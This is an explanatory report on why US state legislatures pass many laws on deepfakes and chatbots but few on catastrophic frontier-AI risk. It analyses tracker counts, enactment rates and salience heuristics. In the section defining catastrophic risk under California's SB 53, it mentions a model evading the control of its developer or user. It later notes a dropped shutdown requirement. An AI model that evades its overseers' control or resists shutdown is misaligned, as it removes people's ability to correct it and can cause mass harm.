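# Why democratic legislatures act on visible AI harms before catastrophic ones

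## What does it mean to say that legislatures favour visible AI harms?

In 2025, US state legislatures enacted 144 laws on artificial intelligence. Of these, 67 (46%) dealt with deepfakes, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI that falsely shows a person doing or saying something. Two of the 144, one in California and one in New York, addressed the risk that the most capable AI models might contribute to a disaster. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

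One psychological explanation for the gap is that voters and officials respond to harms they can picture. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl has a victim, and usually a parent who will call the local representative, while a disaster that no AI system has yet caused has neither. The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and it depends on words that people use loosely.

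### Visible harm and catastrophic risk

A visible harm is one that has already happened to identifiable people and that someone, such as a journalist or a witness at a hearing, can show to others. The standard example is a deepfake of a named pupil. Visible harms may be common or rare, and grave or fairly minor.

Catastrophic risk has a statutory meaning. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model could play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model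 must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would meet it. The official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), mentions only deaths in its summary, which makes the threshold sound stricter than it is. Other definitions set similar thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions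 of dollars in damage, and compares that scale with California's.

The single-incident condition has more effect on what the category includes. If a chatbot contributed to two hundred separate suicides in a year, the definition would exclude them because no single death would reach the threshold. "Catastrophic" in this legal sense therefore refers to harm that arrives all at once, through a few mechanisms, and that has not happened yet, rather than to the largest total harm. Accordingly, the California legislature recorded a "concern" in its findings about what advanced systems could do and named no past disaster.

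People who argue about AI policy often divide harms into near-term and long-term ones, but a near-term harm is not always visible. Hiring software that marks down applicants of one sex or race does harm today, yet the applicants see only a rejection. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explained that people usually detect unfair treatment by comparison, for instance by watching which colleagues win promotion. Automated decisions remove much of what they would compare, so victims "may never realise" that they lost out. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that even a bank customer who knows that an algorithm refused the loan cannot tell whether the algorithm discriminates.

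In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold, which supplies a screening tool to large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. They complained that the company compiled information about them and gave them no chance to view or correct it (Fortune, 2026). Eightfold disputes this and says that its tool works on data "intentionally shared". The suit concerns secrecy rather than bias, but an applicant who cannot see the file has little hope of proving that it was biased.

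Hidden discrimination is useful for testing the psychological explanation. If legislators put documented harms ahead of speculative ones, laws on algorithmic bias should do reasonably well, since researchers have documented it. If legislators respond to what people can see, these laws should struggle along with laws on catastrophe. Colorado passed a broad act on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version that relies mainly on notices to the public. This seems to support the visibility explanation, but only weakly, because the legislature may have been retreating from lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had both sued over the original act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

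### Salience and two habits of judgement

Salience is how readily a problem comes to people's attention, whatever its size or likelihood. A plane crash on the evening news is far more salient than a slow rise in road deaths.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that as this habit spreads from person to person, it shapes law by influencing legislators, agencies and courts.

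Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion worsens this neglect, which can raise public demand for laws against very unlikely dangers.

Legal scholars developed these ideas largely to explain why governments regulate too much. In *Fear and Liberty* (2004), Sunstein treated both habits as sources of excessive regulation. The complaint about AI law is the opposite, that a large risk gets too little regulation. Sunstein allowed for this too, writing that where people rely on availability, the law may control small, memorable risks too tightly and large, unmemorable ones too loosely. Wiener (2016) made that neglect of large risks his main subject in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (he is a law professor, not the California senator of the same name who wrote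 SB 53). He argued that an "unavailability heuristic" leads people to overlook rare catastrophes, and that experts worry about them more than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern for risks people have lived through.

Probability neglect fits the AI case less well, since it should lead anyone with a vivid enough image of an AI disaster to ignore the odds and demand a law at once. Psychology alone therefore does not settle which way legislators will err, because much depends on whether people have such an image.

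### How a US state makes a law

The United States has fifty state legislatures and a federal one, Congress. The states have a general power to legislate on matters such as crime, contracts and consumer protection, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants it, though courts read some of these broadly. The states also produce far more law. *State legislatures have passed 17,160 bills so far this year* (Ryan, 2025) reports that states had enacted that many bills on all subjects by mid-May 2025, compared with five federal bills and resolutions that had become law by late April.

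Anyone can suggest an idea for a bill, but only a member of the legislature can introduce it. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* describes the procedure in California, where each member may introduce up to 35 bills in a two-year session. A committee reviews the bill, both chambers have to approve it, and the governor can then sign or veto it. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* counted 191,600 bills across the 2025–2026 sessions up to June 2026, when some states were still in session. Fewer than 19,000 (9.7%) reached a governor, and governors vetoed 4.4% of those. The enactment rate, the share of introduced bills that become law, was therefore a little over 9% for bills of every kind. Because most bills fail, the failure of an AI bill is alone poor evidence that legislators neglect the subject.

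A legislature can override a veto, but 37 states require a two-thirds majority to do so and seven require three-fifths. Overrides are uncommon outside a few states. Veto rates also vary by state and are highest in Colorado and California, even though one party holds both chambers and the governorship in each. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A count of enacted laws alone would miss that a majority of legislators in the most populous state had already voted to act.

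Federal law can also override state law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Lawyers call this preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a federal statute or regulation may preempt state law expressly or by implication, for instance where the two conflict. At the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no general statute overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast lists the main attempts to do so as a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Zhang and colleagues argue that the executive order changes little, because preempting these laws generally takes an act of Congress.

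The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main things a state law on catastrophic risk would require. It would leave state protections for minors in place. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since called for a version that would let stricter state laws survive. But a state legislator choosing where to spend effort in 2026 could still reasonably pick a bill on children and chatbots because federal law seemed less likely to override it, even without any psychological bias toward visible harms.

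### Three claims that need separate evidence

The thesis that legislatures favour visible AI harms contains three claims:

1. State legislatures have produced many more laws on visible harms than on catastrophic risks.
2. The imbalance is greater than the risks themselves warrant.
3. Salience causes the imbalance.

We can judge whether legislatures favour visible AI harms mostly by counting laws, but the count can mislead because some laws protect people in more states than others. A ban on sexual deepfakes in Ohio does nothing for a victim in Georgia, so every state has a reason to pass its own. A state law on frontier models can protect people far beyond that state. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center suggests that California, New York and Illinois may together set a de facto national standard, because they are large economies and developers are likely to comply with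 the strictest common rule. If so, three frontier laws could protect about as many people as fifty deepfake laws.

Judging whether legislatures favour visible harms too much requires estimating how likely and how severe each harm is, and how much good a statute would do. Counts of legislative activity don't provide those estimates. A level-headed legislature might start with deepfakes if a short criminal provision could easily deal with them and nobody yet knew what an effective law on AI-assisted bioweapons would contain.

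The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because money and organised opposition would produce a similar pattern. Frontier developers and their trade associations can afford to contest a bill clause by clause, while people who make sexual deepfakes of their classmates do not employ lobbyists. The California Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, changes to meet opposition then removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This looks more like bargaining over cost than a failure of imagination, though one bill is not enough to settle the question.

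One of these claims can be true while another is false. Legislators might overlook catastrophic risk because companies pressed them to, and the tilt could then be excessive even though salience had little to do with it. Or salience might steer them towards the right problems. Kuran and Sunstein worried about public panics, but they accepted that campaigns built on striking cases often do good by "overcoming public torpor" about long-neglected problems.

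### The case for dealing with proven harms first

Someone can accept that this imbalance exists and see nothing wrong with it. Deepfakes already have victims, who have a claim on their representatives today. Legislators who know how a harm came about can write a narrow rule against it and later check whether the rule worked. If the harm has never occurred, they have to guess at the mechanism, and a rule based on a bad guess may burden useful research without addressing the danger.

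American law applies a version of this principle to regulators. Sunstein cites a 1980 Supreme Court case in which the leading opinion required the federal workplace safety agency to show that a risk was "significant", which depended on its probability, before regulating it. The requirement doesn't bind legislatures, but the reasoning behind it applies to them too. Rules have costs, so they need a demonstrated problem to justify them.

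The same thinking partly shaped California's approach. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to report on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on the best available research and did not endorse any particular bill. SB 53, which followed, mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. For someone who wants proof before restrictions, this order is sensible because companies have to produce evidence before the state decides what else to require.

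On this view, visibility is often a stand-in for evidence. Deepfakes are vivid but also well documented, and a legislator who acts on them may be responding to the documentation. Wiener gives the strongest reason to doubt that the principle extends to catastrophes. Societies usually improve their laws by learning from experience, and a rare disaster on a large enough scale may leave them no useful second chance. He bases the case for acting early on this inability to learn, not on uncertainty itself. But he also warns that measures against one extreme risk can misplace priorities or make another catastrophe more likely, so a legislature that acts before it has proof still has to compare the dangers of acting with the dangers of waiting.

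## How many AI bills have US states passed on each kind of harm?

The figures come from trackers, which are running lists of AI bills that organisations keep under their own rules. MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients. New York University's Center on Technology Policy (NYU) publishes a count every December. BSA, a trade group for software companies, has counted state AI bills since 2023. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a database that other researchers reuse. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of US politics, has a tracker just for deepfakes.

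All the counts show fast growth in AI legislation after 2023, but their totals for 2025 range from 73 to 159 laws and from 210 to 1,208 bills.

### Totals by year

By September 2023, legislators in 31 states had introduced 191 AI bills, and 14 had become law, according to the BSA figures in Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week*. By February 7, 2024, BSA was tracking 407 bills, up from 67 a year earlier, and nearly half of the new bills concerned deepfakes.

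MultiState's public tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists 635 bills and 99 laws for 2024. BSA counted 113 laws that year, according to the technology site Built In, and NYU Center on Technology Policy's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024) gives the total as "more than 100". MultiState's totals rose to 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, while NYU's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159 laws.

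The 2026 figures cover only part of the year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills by March, more than in all of 2025. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reported that NYU had counted 109 laws by July 1.

| Period | Tracker | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, to September | BSA, in Axios | 191 | 14 |
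| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 |
| 2024 | BSA, in Built In | No figure | 113 |
| 2024 | NYU Center on Technology Policy | No figure | More than 100 |
| 2025 | MultiState, in *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | NYU, in Brennen and colleagues | No figure | 159 |
| 2026, to March | MultiState | 1,561 | No figure |
| 2026, to July 1 | NYU, in Brennen | No figure | 109 |

Comparisons are safest between figures from the same tracker, and even then the dates matter. BSA's rise from 14 laws to 113 overstates the growth, because the first figure leaves out the end of 2023. Another widely quoted series, from Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, is ambiguous. The index's *Policy and Governance* chapter says that the number of state AI laws grew to 49 by 2023 and to 131 a year later, which means states passed 82 laws in 2024 if those are running totals, or 131 if they are annual figures.

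NYU's count for the first half of 2026 is slightly below the 121 it recorded for the same months of 2025. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal pressure on state AI laws may have held some legislatures back. Legislative calendars also account for part of the fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and ten of the states without a new law were still in session in July.

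The full-year total will certainly be higher than 109. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, and more awaited his decision. States added 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025, and a similar number in the second half of 2026 would bring the year's total to about 147. The closest thing to a year-end review so far comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), says that nearly every state legislature in session considered AI bills, but gives no national total.

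### Laws by harm

Sorting the laws by harm is harder because few trackers publish a breakdown and none covers every harm for all three years. Deepfake laws are the best covered. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) sorts them by subject up to July 10, 2025. For sexual deepfakes in earlier years, MultiState's *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws* names statutes from 2023 and counts the states that acted in the first half of 2024.

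About 16 states appear to have passed their first election deepfake laws in 2024. *As deepfakes proliferate legal protections struggle to keep pace*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists five states with such laws before 2024, and Ballotpedia counted 21 at the start of 2025.

Most of the other figures come from MultiState. Its *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) also covers health care, and its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists the laws that put duties on private companies. NYU counts laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. In the table, "no count" means that none of these trackers gives a figure.

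| Harm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | At least 5 laws | By mid-year, 12 states on adult images and 12 on child abuse images, with some overlap | 42 laws by July 10 | MultiState; for 2025, Ballotpedia |
| Election deepfakes | No count | About 16 more states | 8 laws by July 10 | Haynes Boone and Ballotpedia |
| Chatbots and minors | No count | No count | 2 laws on companion chatbots | NYU, in Brennen |
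| Health care | No count | No count | 9 laws by about August | MultiState |
| Algorithmic discrimination, broad laws only | 0 | 1 | 0 | MultiState; for 2025, also Brennen and colleagues |
| Government use | No count | No count | 22 laws | MultiState, in *2025 State of State AI Policy* |
| Frontier safety | 0 | 0 | 2 laws | MultiState and *2025 State of State AI Policy* |

The zeros for 2023 and 2024 are based on MultiState's descriptions of later laws. It calls Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination "first-in-the-nation" and describes the California and New York laws of 2025 as the first AI safety measures that states enacted.

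The zero for discrimination in 2025 covers only broad, stand-alone laws. Texas passed a wider AI act that forbids using AI to discriminate unlawfully, though showing that a system affected groups differently is not enough to prove intent. Connecticut added duties on automated decisions to its existing privacy law. NYU and MultiState agree that no broad discrimination bill became law that year, but they differ on how many were proposed. Brennen and colleagues wrote of "dozens" of comprehensive bills, while MultiState counted about a dozen that would have put broad duties on businesses using AI.

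Laws on government use of AI outnumbered frontier laws by eleven to one in 2025, yet most were passed without a publicised victim. One requires California police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. If legislators acted only on harms that voters could picture, there would be fewer laws like this. Legislators may pass such laws because they find it easier to give orders to their own agencies than to companies.

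Health care laws are also hard to classify. Several limit an insurer's use of AI to refuse treatment. Patients know when an insurer refuses to pay, but they may not know that software was involved. Health care AI legislation kept growing in the first half of 2026, when legislators introduced over 280 bills and 29 became law across 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Manatt advises health care companies and counts any AI law that affects them, including some on chatbots, so its count of 29 is not directly comparable to MultiState's nine.

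### The deepfake figures in detail

Around August 2025, MultiState had found 301 deepfake bills among that year's 1,080 AI bills, 68 of which had become law. Its count of enacted deepfake laws was 65 in November and 67 at the end of the year. The firm must have reclassified a few, since laws are rarely repealed within months.

The August article also says that 68 laws dealt with sexual deepfakes, which would be all of them. That is probably a mistake, because the article's summary says only that "most" did. Ballotpedia's breakdown is more useful. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states had adopted by July 10, 2025, 42 (about two thirds) dealt with sexual material, nine with technology companies and eight (one eighth) with political communications.

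That balance reflects the electoral calendar as well as the harms themselves. Many states passed their election laws in 2024, before the presidential vote. By Ballotpedia's count, states enacted 174 deepfake laws between 2019 and July 2025, 82% of them in 2024 or 2025. That works out to roughly 79 laws in 2024, so states were already passing many deepfake laws a year before the 2025 figures that people usually quote.

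The number of states with a law matters more to a victim than the number of laws, since one state may pass several. States with a law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 in January 2025 to 45 in July 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* listed 46 by January 2026. States with a law on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 by July 2025 and stayed there.

Many state laws on sexual deepfakes cover only adults or only children. The July report counted 33 states with laws on both, but the January page counted 18. Fifteen states are unlikely to have repealed such laws in six months, so one of the figures is probably wrong or out of date. MultiState found only six states with both in mid-2024.

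By about May 2026, states had enacted 15 more deepfake laws, according to Ballotpedia's *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year*, all in states that already had at least one. Forty-seven states had such a law, all except Alaska, Missouri and Ohio. The slower pace is weak evidence that legislators have lost interest, since few states are left to pass a first law.

### The move to companion chatbots in 2026

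Legislators turned much of their attention to chatbots instead. Brennen counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. Fourteen became law, compared with two in all of 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 bills. The 14 laws do not include California's later chatbot laws.

States controlled by either party have also passed laws on the subject. California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed the two laws of 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control each passed one.

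The jump from two to 14 depends partly on counting only laws about "companion" chatbots. MultiState's list for 2025 includes three other chatbot laws. Maine required businesses to tell customers when they might mistake a chatbot for a person, Utah regulated mental health chatbots, and New Hampshire made chatbot operators liable for knowingly encouraging a child towards self-harm, sexual conduct or other dangers. Including these raises the 2025 figure to five, so chatbot legislation still grew quickly, but from a higher starting point.

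States acted more slowly on frontier safety over the same months. A handful introduced bills like California's and New York's, but by July only the Illinois legislature had passed one. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for employees of frontier developers who report wrongdoing. Broad laws on algorithmic discrimination did even worse, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of the idea.

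### Why the totals differ

In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data policy, tracked 210 AI bills in 42 states. MultiState tracked 1,208 in all 50. Both were counting bills in the same legislatures, so nearly all of the difference comes from which kinds of AI bills each chose to include.

MultiState, which serves clients with very different interests, uses a broad definition. Its list includes bills on driverless cars and facial recognition, bills that set up study groups, and budget items that pay for AI education. The Forum wanted to know which bills could affect companies that develop or use AI. Its report on the year, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), therefore left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education. These exclusions remove most deepfake laws,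 since states usually deal with sexual deepfakes by amending their criminal codes.

The choice of source greatly affects the comparison between visible and catastrophic harms. MultiState counts 67 deepfake laws and two frontier laws. The supplement by Gluck and colleagues lists 20 bills that passed both chambers, of which five concern chatbots and two concern frontier models. In the Forum's tracker of introduced bills, the two categories for frontier models and AI safety made up 8.3% of the total, and chatbots made up 3.8%. Someone who read only this tracker could conclude that legislators in 2025 gave more attention to the dangers of advanced AI than to chatbots. That would be a fair reading of proposals to regulate companies, but it would miss the large body of criminal law on deepfakes.

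Trackers can disagree even about a single subject. For 2025, CAID, another tracker of state AI legislation, counted 125 deepfake bills, while MultiState counted 301. Ballotpedia's figures add up to 335, including bills carried over from 2024. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, sorts NCSL's list by theme and puts only 64 bills under deepfakes and biometrics together. It has separate themes for child safety and for labelling AI content, and many deepfake bills would fit either.

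*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the other counts. It used a list from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, which had 260 AI measures by June 27, 2025. The list included 53 bills on sexual images and 33 on elections, none of which had been signed into law. Employment had the most laws, with six. Two weeks later, Ballotpedia counted 42 new laws on sexual deepfakes. Different definitions could explain some of the missing laws, but hardly all of them. Ballotpedia's figure is more credible, because Ballotpedia tracks deepfake bills individually and MultiState reached a similar total for deepfakes as a whole.

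In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers as companion bills, so two bills produce one law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills introduced but one law passed, which makes the state's bills look less successful than they are.

Some lists also include measures that regulate nobody. Ballotpedia's deepfake tracker has categories for studies and for resolutions, which usually record a legislature's opinion without changing the law. Of the 144 laws MultiState lists for 2025, 27 impose no duties and instead do things such as create a task force or allow tests of driverless cars.

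Cut-off dates explain many of the smaller discrepancies. MultiState counted 136 laws for 2025 in November and 144 at the end of the year, and its public tracker now shows 145. Its November list included two Virginia laws that the governor had signed in 2024, because Virginia's session straddled both years. The Forum counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not yet signed it. Three of the California bills on the Forum's list, including one on children's chatbots, are missing from MultiState's later list of laws that impose duties on companies.

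Twenty-three states let unfinished bills from 2025 continue into 2026, and a tracker can include or exclude them from its 2026 total. This may be one reason MultiState counted 1,561 AI bills in March 2026 when NCSL counted just over 800, the figure given in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

People also get different totals from the same database. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) that NCSL tracked 589 "private sector" AI bills in 2025. Gluck and colleagues counted 295 bills on NCSL's list that placed an obligation on industry. Both figures may be right, because a bill can concern private companies without requiring anything of them.

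At the low end, the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported 73 AI laws in 27 states for 2025, less than half of NYU's 159 in 46 states. The coalition's chief executive called 2025 the year AI harms "became tangible", and a list built around such harms would be shorter than one that also includes state purchasing rules and study groups.

Finally, many bills deal with more than one subject, so adding up the categories would count some laws twice. The Forum files a Utah law on mental health chatbots under health, chatbots and liability. Such overlap is common in its data. Its smallest category is 0.4%, which would be less than one bill out of 210, so the percentages must be shares of a larger number of entries, probably about 240. Ballotpedia also gives its deepfake bills several labels. A law that bans sexual deepfakes and makes websites remove them can appear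 in its figures for both sexual material and technology companies.

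## What do the bill counts show, and what do they hide?

A subject can take up a large share of new laws because legislators introduce many bills on it, because those bills pass unusually often, or both. Some simple arithmetic separates the two. Suppose legislators introduce B bills on AI and enact L of them, and that one category accounts for b of the bills and l of the laws. Then:

l/L = (b/B) × [(l/b) ÷ (L/B)]

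A category's share of AI laws equals its share of AI bills multiplied by its relative enactment rate, which is the category's enactment rate divided by the rate for all AI bills.

In 2025, deepfake bills made up 301 of the 1,208 AI bills (24.9%) and 67 of the 144 that became law (46.5%). Their enactment rate was 22.3%, 1.87 times the 11.9% rate for all AI bills. This comparison understates the difference because the overall rate includes the deepfake bills. Of the other 907 AI bills, only 77 became law (8.5%), so a deepfake bill was about 2.6 times as likely to pass as any other AI bill.

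These figures mix two dates. MultiState counted the 301 deepfake bills around August, when its total was 1,080, while the other numbers are from the end of the year. If deepfake bills kept pace with AI bills generally, there would have been about 337 by December, and the calculation would be 27.9% times 1.67. The result is still 46.5%, because the number of deepfake bills cancels out. The deepfake share of laws is therefore reliable, but how much of it comes from introduction and how much from passage is approximate.

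The deepfake share of enacted AI laws also depends on the date of the count. In August, fewer than 11% of the 1,080 bills had become law, and 68 of those laws, or at least 57% of them, concerned deepfakes. The share fell later in the year as California and other states finished work on other kinds of AI bills.

Some trackers give both bills and laws for other subjects:

| Subject | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate | Source |
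|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 301 | 68 | 23% | MultiState, August 2025 |
| Government use | 64 | 13 | 20% | MultiState, August 2025 |
| Health care | 83 | 9 | 11% | MultiState, August 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% | Brennen, July 2026 |

Bills on government use of AI passed almost as often as bills on deepfakes, though few of the government-use bills respond to a publicised victim. A high enactment rate is therefore weak evidence that a harm is salient. Both kinds of bill usually cost AI companies little, which may matter more than salience in whether they pass.

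### Frontier bills

Frontier bills are harder to count. Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation* (2025) named frontier safety as one of six main categories of state AI bill, but the list doesn't show how many bills each category contains. The best available figure comes from Gluck and colleagues, who gave 2.9% of their category labels for 2025 to frontier models, or about seven bills. Two passed, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The estimate fits MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), which puts the number of AI safety bills at "only a handful" each session.

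Seven frontier bills made up 0.6% of the total that MultiState counted as introduced in 2025. They were enacted at 2.4 times the average rate, so they made up 1.4% of the laws. This calculation combines counts from two trackers, but the Future of Privacy Forum's data alone give a similar relative rate. Of its 210 bills, 160 placed obligations on industry, and 20 of those passed both chambers. Frontier bills were 4.4% of the 160 and 10% of the 20, so they passed at 2.3 times the average rate.

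So frontier bills, once introduced, seem to have passed more often than average, but seven bills are too few to establish this. Even if each had only the average 11.9% chance of passing, independently of the rest, two or more would pass about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying passage rate runs from 4% to 71%. If New York's governor had vetoed the RAISE Act, the observed rate would have been 14%, close to the average.

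The result also depends on what counts as a frontier bill. Gluck and colleagues have a separate category for AI safety, which includes safety testing and whistleblower protection. Adding its bills would bring the total to as many as 20, and the enactment rate could then be as low as 10%, slightly below average.

The 2026 session adds little. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists eight bills in six states on catastrophic risks from advanced models. Illinois then passed a bill that was not on that list, so at least nine bills produced one law. Four of the eight, in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, also contained protections for children, such as a duty to publish a child safety plan. Someone counting bills could reasonably put these four under either visible harms or catastrophic ones. None of the four had become law by July,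 so adding a more visible harm did not obviously help them.

### Introduction or passage

In 2025 states enacted 67 deepfake laws and two frontier laws, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Legislators introduced 301 deepfake bills and seven frontier bills, a ratio of 43 to 1. On this count, the whole gap arose at introduction, and the votes narrowed it slightly. On a broader count of 20 frontier and safety bills, legislators introduced about 15 times as many deepfake bills, and those passed about 2.2 times as often. Introduction still accounts for most of the gap. This conclusion is much more reliable than any estimate of the frontier enactment rate, because no plausible count of frontier bills comes near 301.

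States passed more companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 mainly because legislators introduced more bills. By Brennen's count, these bills passed at a rate not far above the 2025 average for all AI bills. In 2025 Gluck and colleagues had found only about nine chatbot bills of any kind, five of which passed both chambers.

Although any member can introduce a bill, the tilt in the counts may not reflect only what legislators care about, because they also consider what can pass. A member who expects AI companies to defeat a frontier bill may never write one, in which case lobbying would lower the count even though no bill was defeated. The counts also depend on how many bills legislators use to cover a subject. They often write separate bills on sexual deepfakes of adults, sexual deepfakes of children and election deepfakes, while a frontier proposal usually fits into one.

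Enactment rates have a similar problem, because they depend on a bill's sponsor as well as its subject. In the Forum's data, Republicans sponsored 25% of the bills introduced but 41% of those enacted, so their bills passed into law at 1.6 times the overall rate. Subject may explain some of the difference, since 43% of Republican bills dealt with government use of AI and related strategy, compared with 27% of Democratic bills. The trackers do not publish enough detail to separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the subject.

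### Whom the laws bind

Counting laws treats a ban on one kind of image and a set of duties for an entire industry as equal. *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 laws of 2025 by whom they bind:

- 28 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI;
- 22 apply only to government bodies;
- 27 impose no duties at all;
- the remaining 67 mostly punish or forbid particular misuses of AI, or let victims sue.

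Deepfake laws make up most of the last group. A typical one makes it a crime to create or share a sexual deepfake of someone without that person's consent. It applies to the person who makes or shares the image and requires nothing of the company whose software produced it.

The difference between bills and enacted laws matters in the argument over federal preemption. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills as a sign that the states were taking fifty different approaches. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) responded with MultiState's November 2025 figures, which showed only 26 enacted laws that directly regulated AI companies. The number of enacted laws is the better guide to the burden on companies, but the bills are still relevant to the question of which harms legislators noticed.

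Counting only the laws that bind companies lowers the ratio of deepfake to frontier-model legislation from 33 to 1 to about 1 to 1. MultiState described each of the 26 laws on its November list, and two concern sexual deepfakes. A California law makes businesses liable for knowingly or recklessly helping a deepfake pornography service operate. A Texas law requires websites that generate sexual images to check users' ages and requires apps to use source images only of adults who have consented. The year-end total of 28 laws includes two on frontier models.

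That probably undercounts the deepfake laws. MultiState also mentions a Texas law that gives websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, but leaves it off the list of 26. Ballotpedia lists rules for technology companies among the three most common topics of state deepfake laws adopted by July 2025, so there may be several more such laws. Even so, leaving out laws aimed at individual users removes most of the imbalance.

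Of the 26 laws that bind companies, more deal with health care than with deepfakes or any other subject. Nine do so, for instance by barring insurers from using software alone to refuse treatment. Another five concern chatbots.

Bill counts can also be adjusted for how many of the intended companies each law reaches. SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the law reaches most of the leading developers. The New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and cover few additional companies, although Illinois also requires independent audits. It took laws in 46 states to give victims of sexual deepfakes comparable coverage.

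This way of counting can make the frontier laws look stronger than they are, because coverage doesn't measure how much a law requires. A deepfake law usually bans the harm itself, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report to the state. Only state attorneys general can enforce the three frontier laws, so people harmed by a violation could not sue under them.

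A count also cannot show how a bill changed before it became law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, compares six state frontier bills. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all left this out. Texas' general AI act lost many of its duties on private companies before it passed, but it still counts as one law, just as it would have with all of them.

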